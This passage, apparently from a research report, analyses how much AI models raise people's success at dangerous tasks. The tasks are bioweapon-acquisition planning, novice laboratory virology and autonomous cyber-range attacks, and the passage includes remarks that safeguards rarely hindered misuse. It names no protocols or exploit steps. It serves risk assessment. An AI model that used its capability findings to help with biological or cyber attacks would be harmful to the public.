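Safeguards are another possible limit on the dose. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with AI didn't indicate any difficulty overcoming them, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder realistic misuse. The evidence for this is thin, because the figure counts people who didn't mention a problem in their written comments, which the researchers sorted using automated methods. The same sorting found AI refusals in the comments of 22% of participants in the condition without AI and 25% in the condition with it.

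### When AI help misleads its users

Deferring to a model raises a user's score only if the model is right more often than the user would be. In the equation above, a higher $u$ lowers the score whenever $q$ is smaller than $b$. This is most likely when users are well trained or the subject is too new for the model to know much about it.

Both conditions held in a small trial that the biologist Kevin Esvelt describes in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). He asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar kind of biological threat. Those who used AI did slightly worse than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant, so the trial is better evidence of no gain than of harm. Still, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) misled some participants, and specialists in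 the subject might have spotted the errors.

RAND's teams had similar trouble. Those with the more talkative of its two models scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams, again not a significant difference. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the teams may have accepted wrong information or lost time checking it. One team praised the model for giving them what they needed and then produced the lowest-scoring of the 12 main plans, so users' impressions of how much AI has helped are evidently not a substitute for a control group.

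If weak models mislead people, the uplift curve could dip below the baseline before it rises. The Hill equation can't produce that shape because it assumes that any dose gives at least a little benefit. None of these trials establishes such a dip, but a researcher who assumes that AI help is never harmful would not find one.

### Anthropic's trials from one model to the next

A proper dose series would give similar people the same task with successive models. Anthropic's trials come closest. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, lists a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for the other six.

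In May 2025, Anthropic described its trial of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in their joint system card, the test report a developer publishes when it releases a model. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

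Later trials used a virology task. In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, the participants had PhD-level training, and secondary accounts say they scored 1.97 times as high as the control group. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), gives the number of critical errors with that model and with Claude Opus 4.6. One secondary account gives the control score as 27%, and another gives it as 37%.

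| Model | Task and participants | Control score | Score with AI | Ratio | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Acquisition plan, earlier round | — | — | 2.1, later revised to 1.53 | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Acquisition plan, 8–10 contractors per group | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | Every participant made some |
| Claude Opus 4 | Acquisition plan, 8–10 contractors per group | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | Every participant made some |
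| Claude Opus 4.5 | Virology task, PhD-level biologists | — | — | 1.97 | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Virology task | 27% or 37% | — | — | 6.6 on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Virology task | 27% or 37% | 68% (agentic) | — | 4.3 on average |

The word "agentic" suggests that Mythos Preview did much of that work by itself, so the 68% may not be comparable with the scores of people who used Claude as an assistant.

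Scores rose and errors fell wherever two models were tested in the same trial. The ratios show no steady trend, and much of their variation comes from changes in the trials. Sonnet 3.7 is the clearest example. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, gives its original ratio as about 2.1, but this fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its marking scheme. Sonnet 4 helped slightly more on the same updated scheme, with a ratio of 1.70, though comparing that with the original 2.1 would suggest it helped less.

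The fall in uplift from 2.53 times with Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5 is also weak evidence that uplift was levelling off. The task had changed, and people with PhDs have less room to multiply their scores if they start from a higher baseline.

The fairest comparison is within the May 2025 trial, where the control group scored 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The increases of 17 and 21 points look close to proportional, but the groups were small, and Anthropic reports margins of 11 to 13 points on each average. If those margins are standard errors, neither increase is clearly different from zero. If they measure the spread among participants, both increases are probably real. Anthropic adds that the Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one.

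Even with exact scores, the shape of the curve would depend on how the capability gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is measured. When the models carried out virology design tasks by themselves, Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one test, while on another they scored 0.64 and 0.72. The same 21-point gain in people's plans looks more than three times as steep when plotted against the second test as against the first. Release dates are no better as a scale, because a newer model isn't always more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on the market.

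### Better plans that would still fail

Critical errors matter more than scores for anyone worried about a completed attack. In the May 2025 trial, Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 points, but every participant in every group made at least one critical error. If the trial had counted only plans without critical errors, it would have found no uplift. Anthropic later stressed in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group.

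As critical errors become less frequent, the share of plans without any could eventually rise suddenly. Suppose these errors occur independently, so that the number in a plan follows a Poisson distribution. If plans contain $m$ critical errors on average, the share with none is $e^{-m}$.

| Average critical errors per plan | Share of plans with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.14% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 1.4% |
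| 2.0 (if the next model removed as many again) | 14% |

On these assumptions, flawless plans would have become ten times as common from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but a trial with a few dozen participants would probably not have recorded one with either model. Another improvement of the same size would make them common enough to appear in almost any trial. A steady fall in errors would therefore look like no change between the first two models and then a threshold at the third.

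The assumption of independence may well be wrong. If a few participants make hardly any errors and the rest make many, flawless plans would appear earlier and become common more slowly. Researchers could distinguish these cases using the number of errors in each plan, but not the average alone. The last few errors may also be the hardest to remove, in which case the next model would remove fewer than 2.3. Anthropic calls trials of this kind much weaker proxies for real attempts, which depend on materials, persistence and tacit knowledge as well as a good plan.

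## What have trials in real laboratories found?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues ran the trial for Active Site, a research non-profit, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

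### Five tasks in eight weeks

The core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a further task in measuring RNA. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total) and chose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

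| Task | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The rounded figures come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers. They cover everyone in the trial, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

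The effect was clearest in cell culture, where the difference of 13.5 points narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was 17 points and statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The model uses results from the other tasks to inform the estimate for a task with few successes, and it accounts for some people being better at all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate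 is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become 2.9 times as likely. The model's estimate for the sequence is much lower, probably because cloning showed no gain and because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. The percentages in the table imply that 14 people in the AI group produced the virus and 12 completed the cloning. If those successes were unrelated, about two people would have done both, but four did. In the internet group, chance would predict one or two such people, and there were five. (Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who did both had completed the whole sequence.)

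Success at one step of a dangerous task apparently predicts success at the next, at least among novices. These numbers are small, but other direct evidence is rare. The correlation makes the curve for the whole task less steep than the number of tasks alone would suggest.

### More progress without more completions

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people got through each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The only exception was the last step of the cloning task. (Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17.)

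The steps in a task come one after another and involve the same people, so leads at different steps are not independent evidence. If AI only encouraged ten more people to start a task, the AI group could lead at every later step without any further help. Treating each step as a separate coin toss therefore overstates the evidence, giving one group about a 1 in 180,000 chance of leading at 21 or more. The analysis by task is a better guide. For each task, it gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. On the halfway marks that the researchers had set in advance, the AI group was ahead in every task except virus production, where it was slightly behind.

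AI can help more people get further through a task without increasing the number who finish, if one step is a bottleneck. Suppose that out of 100 people without AI, 40 start the task, 20 reach the last step, and 10 pass it. Out of 100 people with AI, 60 start, 30 reach the last step, and 10 pass it. The share who pass the last step falls from half to a third, which can happen even if AI makes no one worse at that step. AI may have helped ten more people reach it who would otherwise have given up, and who lacked the skill to finish.

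The standard for passing also matters, because when it is strict, people can get much better at a task before many of them pass. To reach the halfway mark in cloning, participants needed one finished product with no more than ten errors. Full success required two products with no errors except those on a permitted list.

Participants may also have run out of time. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps are more likely to succeed eventually. If so, a longer trial could have turned some of the extra progress into completions. Nobody has tested this, and more time would not help people stuck at a true bottleneck.

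### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They assumed 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Cell culture was easier than they expected, but cloning and virus production were much harder.

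Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubled odds would have meant that about 12% of the AI group finished, nearly twice the share in the internet group, and tripled odds about 17%.

Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group, changing the ratio of their completion rates from 0.79 to 1.18. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Each group would need a little over 200 people for a rise from 6.6% to 12% to be twice as large as the usual chance variation.

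The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Even at the top of the pooled model's interval, 2.62 times the baseline, about 17% of novices would finish. In Righetti's risk scenario, AI makes science graduates eleven times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The models of mid-2025 almost certainly fell far short of that for these participants. Either a true ratio of 1.5 or no effect would fit the data well.

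### Did people who used AI more do better?

Hong and colleagues could compare heavier and lighter users of AI only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The researchers write that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship".

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In the estimate, heavier use is associated with a higher success rate, and the interval is wide. If the average success rate in the AI group is 69%, an odds ratio of 1.39 corresponds to about 75%, and the ends of the interval correspond to 61% and 86%. These results are consistent with moderate harm from heavier use, no effect, or a large benefit.

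The main problem was that participants chose their own dose, and a narrower interval would not have solved it. The invented example below has equal numbers of quick learners and strugglers. The strugglers ask for more help, and heavy use adds 15 percentage points to everyone's chance of success.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Success among quick learners | 80% | 95% |
| Success among strugglers | 45% | 60% |
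| Share who are quick learners | 75% | 25% |
| Overall success | 71% | 69% |

Heavy users do slightly worse overall, even though heavy use helps everyone. The bias could also make heavy use look more helpful than it is, and only a trial that assigned people to different amounts of use could remove it.

The measure of use was crude as well. Hong and colleagues counted the average number of tokens per session, which reflects how much text passed through the model, not how useful it was. Someone who pasted long DNA sequences into a chat for the cloning task would look like a heavy user in an analysis of cell culture. A result for cell culture also may not apply to cloning, where the models often gave wrong answers, because using a model more may not help if it is usually wrong.

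Comparing the two groups avoids self-selection, and the group with access to AI did 13.5 points better on the same task. The trial therefore offers some evidence that access to AI helps with cell culture, but almost none about how the benefit changes with the amount of use.

Hong and colleagues also looked for types of people who gained more from AI, and found none. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better at cell culture by about the same amount in both groups (odds ratios of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it), so AI doesn't seem to have closed the gap between high and low scorers. Everyone in the trial was a novice, so the trial can't show whether trained people would have gained more.

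### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Before starting the practical work in the cloning task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. These choices require no manual skill, so AI should be good at helping with them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (SecureBio and RAND), used participants' laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had tried in their last attempt. It found that many people had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had suggested that nearly everyone chose correctly, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 finished, and the reanalysis found that poor technique was often not the reason the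 other 44 failed.

| Stage | People in the AI group | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Finished the task | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the hands-on stage, and on the new count, 12 of 29 (41%) did. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group, a difference that would probably have been significant.

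But this calculation assumes that the 31 people who chose wrongly would have been as good at the practical work as the 29 who chose correctly. They may well have been less careful or less able, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether they would have failed anyway. If they had succeeded half as often as the 29, the total would be about 18 instead of 25. Counting only the last attempt may also exaggerate the role of bad choices, because someone who first chose correctly, failed because of poor technique, and then switched to the wrong fragments would count as having chosen wrongly.

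These figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show that AI misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. Novices with a search engine could have made the same mistakes. But Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

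Even with 25 successes at cloning, the main result would have changed much less than the cloning result. Only 14 people (18%) in the AI group produced the virus, so at most 14 could have completed all three core tasks. If the 13 additional people who completed the cloning were no more likely than others to be among those 14, the number completing all three tasks would have risen from four to about six.

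Rodriguez and colleagues also compared advice from the 2025 models with advice from 2026 models. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. The improvement with poor prompts may matter as much as the reduction in mistakes, because novices often don't know what information a model needs. The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. But they compared only the models' advice, and nobody has yet shown that the newer advice helps novices finish more laboratory work.

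The cloning task shows how a response threshold could arise. Good technique is useless if the fragments are wrong, so completions could rise suddenly once a model can reliably choose the right ones. But on these figures, perfect advice about fragments and methods would at most double the number of people who finished the cloning, because 17 of the 29 who had both right still failed.

### The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

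*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot with more encouraging results for AI, but it had only ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with no laboratory experience. Over three days, they had to get bacteria to make a particular protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
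|---|---|---|
| Passed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. With groups this small and only one success in the internet group, the result would have been significant only if all five people with AI had succeeded. One more person in each group finished on a second attempt, bringing the totals to two with the internet and four with AI, although the paper gives the internet total as three.

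When participants got stuck, an expert helped them continue. The pilot therefore compared AI plus occasional expert help with the internet plus occasional expert help. The researchers warn against using the results to judge how well people would do without expert help.

The researchers learned more from watching the participants. In early tests, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, but they found it distracting and mostly relied on its written instructions. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

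The researchers recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for an effect to appear. The risk, as the Active Site trial shows, is that such a task can be too hard for most people even with AI.

### How much does tacit knowledge matter?

The usual explanation for these modest results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes with practice. The Los Alamos researchers say the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. If they are right, better models might keep improving people's plans while adding little to their success in the laboratory.

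Some of the evidence from the Active Site trial fits this view. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, possibly because technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

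*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, SecureBio, October 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers both skills that take days to learn and judgement that takes years. The article gives these rough estimates.

| Skill | Time needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
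| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, that training materials are easy to find, and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

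Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers or teammates. The Active Site participants had neither, yet about four in five passed the warm-up, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and they say the high success rate challenges this assumption. So Jia and colleagues seem to be right about at least some basic techniques.

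The low completion rate for the whole sequence doesn't contradict their estimates either. The trial's 156 hours are about four full working weeks, near the bottom of their range for learning to carry out a procedure reliably. Many more people might have finished with more time.

A better reason to doubt the estimates by Jia and colleagues is that experienced scientists may misjudge how novices will do. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the virologists' median forecast for the internet group was more than four times the actual figure. Superforecasters, most of whom presumably had much less laboratory experience, forecast 8%, which was close to the actual figure.

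The reanalysis of the cloning task partly supports both sides. Many failures that had looked like poor technique began with a wrong choice on a computer, which better advice could prevent. But most of the people who chose correctly still didn't finish, even though they had unlimited attempts within the eight weeks. Some may have lacked manual skill, and others may have run out of time or made further mistakes that AI could have caught.

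The main disagreement is about what a dangerous task requires. The trial can't settle it because the separate exercises left out parts of a real attempt, and because the harmless virus is, according to Active Site, generally considered simpler to make than influenza. If a real attempt needs only the skills in the first rows of the table, laboratory inexperience will be a weak barrier, with or without AI. If it needs someone to diagnose unfamiliar failures, the result will depend on whether AI can do that from a novice's description or photographs.

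### A repeat with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. Active Site says it wants to repeat its trial regularly and extend the method to people with more training, such as PhD students.

The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expect slow change. After learning the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their forecasts for 2026 agreed closely, with the middle half between 6% and 7.5%. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many people had failed because of a choice that newer models apparently handle better.

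A repeat trial of the same size could not test those forecasts well, because 7% of 77 people is about five and 11% is about eight. It would be much better at detecting a sudden rise. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), says the first trial settled much of the disagreement about what novices can do unaided, so the implications of a later gain of, say, 15 percentage points would be clearer. Such a gain would mean about 16 or 17 completions in the AI group instead of four, which a trial of the original size would probably detect.

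## What do cyber tasks show about partial and complete success?

Simulated cyber attacks show the uplift curve more clearly than laboratory work does, because evaluators can repeat them easily, count each step, and set how much computation the model may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are closed networks built with deliberate weaknesses. The model attacks these networks without human help. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

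### From half the steps to the whole attack

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and had never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished that range.

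The latest figures come from a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), published in July and updated in August. The leading US models, which the assessment doesn't name, averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished 6 and 7 times in 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once in 10 attempts. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, averaged 11 steps, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 got in late 2025.

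From Opus 4.5 to the leading models of July 2026, average progress therefore rose steadily, from roughly 11 steps to 16, 22 and 28.5. The share of attempts that completed the attack stayed at 0% from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then rose to 30% and about 65%. Someone who counted only complete attacks would have missed the progress between the first two models and then seen a jump.

### Were the steps equally hard?

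These results allow a rough test of the chain model, in which the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose every step has the same success rate $p$ and the first failure ends the attempt. The average number of steps completed is then

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

An average of 16 steps implies that $p$ is about 95.3%, and that $p^{32}$, the chance of finishing, is about 22%. The chance that all ten of Opus 4.6's attempts would fall short is then about 9%, which is weak evidence that one or more steps are harder than the rest.

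The table shows the same calculation for the other models. The last row is based on the assumption that the average of 28.5 steps applies to the two models that finished 6 and 7 times.

| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Predicted finishes | Actual finishes | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 24% |
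| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 24% |
| Two leading US models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 15.9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10% |

All four rows show fewer finishes than the equal-steps model predicts. Together they have 17 in 50 attempts, against a prediction of about 25, though no single shortfall is surprising by itself. The unfinished attempts also got further than predicted, with Mythos Preview's averaging about 18 steps rather than about 13. Both patterns would appear if most attempts got through the early steps and many then got stuck at the same place.

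AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its ranges as sequential attack chains, but a failure doesn't end an attempt. The model can keep trying until it has used 100 million tokens, so multiplying its first-try success rates for each step would underestimate its chance of completing the chain.

If all steps are equally hard, a model can retry any of them, and only the token limit stops it, then the number of steps completed roughly follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 16 steps, the chance of completing all 32 is about 0.03%, so ten attempts without a finish are expected even if no step is especially hard. These assumptions don't fit Mythos Preview's results. With an average of 22 steps, each attempt would have less than a 3% chance of finishing, and three or more finishes in ten attempts would happen about once in 500 sets of ten.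 Its attempts varied more than equal steps and free retries would predict, probably because some got stuck for good while others went straight through.

Checking whether a model still progresses with more tokens helps to distinguish running out of tokens from getting stuck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the five models studied on this range, including Opus 4.6, were still completing more steps at 100 million tokens. At least some of Opus 4.6's failures may therefore be due to the token limit. The newer Mythos Preview had levelled off short of 32 steps, which looks more like a bottleneck. Even this is uncertain, because AISI had written in May that recent models would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens.

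Levelling off also doesn't show what kind of bottleneck a model has hit. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says that such a record can't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Trouble with long plans could stop a model at any late step, even if no single step were unusually hard.

### Tokens as a dose

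Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial chose their own dose of AI, but in cyber tests the evaluators set it, as a limit on tokens. They also record how many tokens a model had used when it succeeded, so one set of long attempts shows how many would have succeeded under any lower limit. (A model that knew it had less to spend might work differently.)

AISI and the security company Irregular used this method on collections of short, self-contained hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. The same gain takes 2 million extra tokens when the limit starts at 2 million, but 50 million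 extra when it starts at 50 million. Plotted against tokens, the curve is therefore steepest at the start and then flattens, which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce.

Yet AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. The two results are consistent because tasks differ in how much work they need. Across 78 of AISI's tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, the fewest tokens that any model needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions. Because each task has its own minimum, raising the limit lets models complete more of them, and average success across many tasks rises smoothly, as it does across a varied group of people. An attacker who wants to complete one particular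 task still needs at least that task's minimum number of tokens.

A low token limit can also hide how quickly models are improving. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the most capable models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, the upward trend in horizons across models was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Differences between models are therefore much larger at a high token dose than at a low one. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

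More tokens don't help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than the usual limit on a set of difficult medical questions, and scores barely moved. Feedback seems to be part of the reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback, and 25 when the evaluators told them whether each answer was right. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, as it can with software. This supports the idea that abrupt gains should come earlier in cyber security than in laboratory biology.

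### Trials with people

There is less evidence about people who use AI for cyber tasks. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as well. The model did not significantly increase how much they completed, and novices benefited only marginally. Success varied so much between people that the study could detect only a large effect. Because everyone used the AI in the second hour, the study also can't separate its effect from the effects of practice, tiredness and whatever difficulties remained after the first hour.

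*An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) found that GPT-4, working alone, outperformed 88.5% of the human players in one hacking competition. But feedback from people significantly reduced its failures, so a user's skill still mattered. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used a system of AI agents to attempt challenges from a national contest. A case study of one person can show how a novice works with such a system, but not how much it raises novices' success rates.

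### From stages of an attack to expected losses

Neither a range nor a hacking contest measures harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to get from test scores to yearly losses in dollars. Most of the team's leaders work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They modelled nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states, each with the same four factors:

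$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

To estimate an attack's probability of success, the model divides it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' objectives. It includes a stage only if failing it would ruin the whole attack. The probability of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker passed the one before. Where an attacker could use several methods within a stage, the model specifies whether all of them must work or any one is enough.

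They then estimated each factor in a world without useful AI, mostly from reports of past attacks. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked experts to imagine a system that could solve every task in a benchmark up to a certain difficulty, and to say how each factor would change. Each benchmark had five such levels, so the experts were in effect drawing dose-response curves. A computer simulation combined the answers, and each draw used the same expert's answers for all the factors.

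In this model, changes that would not look alarming on their own can together raise losses sharply. If AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage by 20% each, and multiplied the success rate at each of ten stages by 1.05, yearly losses would be 2.8 times as high.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised estimated losses above the baseline, and systems able to solve every benchmark task raised them significantly further. None of the four factors dominated, and AI didn't consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. But nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the full set, Murray and colleagues relied on a language model that played five imaginary experts. Where they could compare the two, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than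 ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The model is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve than its five levels suggest. Human experts' estimates rose more sharply on one benchmark than on the other, possibly only because the five tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty. To save time, the team didn't ask how AI would change factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Leaving out one such stage matters little, but if an attack included five of them at 85%, perfect help with all five would more than double its overall success rate.

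### When the model does the whole task

In the biology trials, people had to understand the model's advice and carry it out. On a cyber range, the model does the work, so the user's skill no longer limits the result. If a model completes the task 60% of the time by itself, a novice with no chance of succeeding unaided gains an uplift of 60 percentage points just by starting it. An expert who would have succeeded anyway mainly saves time.

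This could also make the curve for a population much steeper. If the model needs no help from its user, differences between people no longer spread out their thresholds. Everyone with access crosses the threshold at the same time, and the share of people who can succeed rises as fast as the model's completion rate.

Low completion rates are also less reassuring because the user can start again. A model that completes a task in 10% of attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, so 20 attempts would cost roughly $900 to $1,700. On a real network, however, each failure might alert the defenders.

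The ranges leave out that risk. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers made sure that a path to the end exists. Each attempt begins with the attacker already inside the network. If only 5% of novices could get that far, a model that finished 60% of the time from there would bring their overall success to 3%. The bottleneck would then be getting into the network, which the ranges don't test.

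Access to the model can also be a bottleneck, but mainly while its developer hosts it. AISI found that the best downloadable models trailed the most capable closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests, and CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attacks.

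## What experiment would tell a proportional gain from a threshold?

The hardest part of such an experiment is choosing a unit for the dose. Suppose researchers give each of four groups of novices a different AI model for the same dangerous task, and want to know whether success rises evenly or suddenly from the weakest model to the strongest. Suppose also that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order but space them differently.

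| Model | Success with its help | Score on benchmark X | Score on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40 | 20 |
| B | 6% | 45 | 21 |
| C | 24% | 50 | 39 |
| D | 25% | 55 | 40 |

Success stays almost flat, jumps, and then stays almost flat again when plotted against benchmark X, but the same results form a straight line against benchmark Y, with each extra benchmark point adding one percentage point. Whenever success keeps rising from model to model, some scale will turn the results into a straight line and another will turn them into a step. If researchers know only which models are stronger, they therefore can't determine the shape of the curve.

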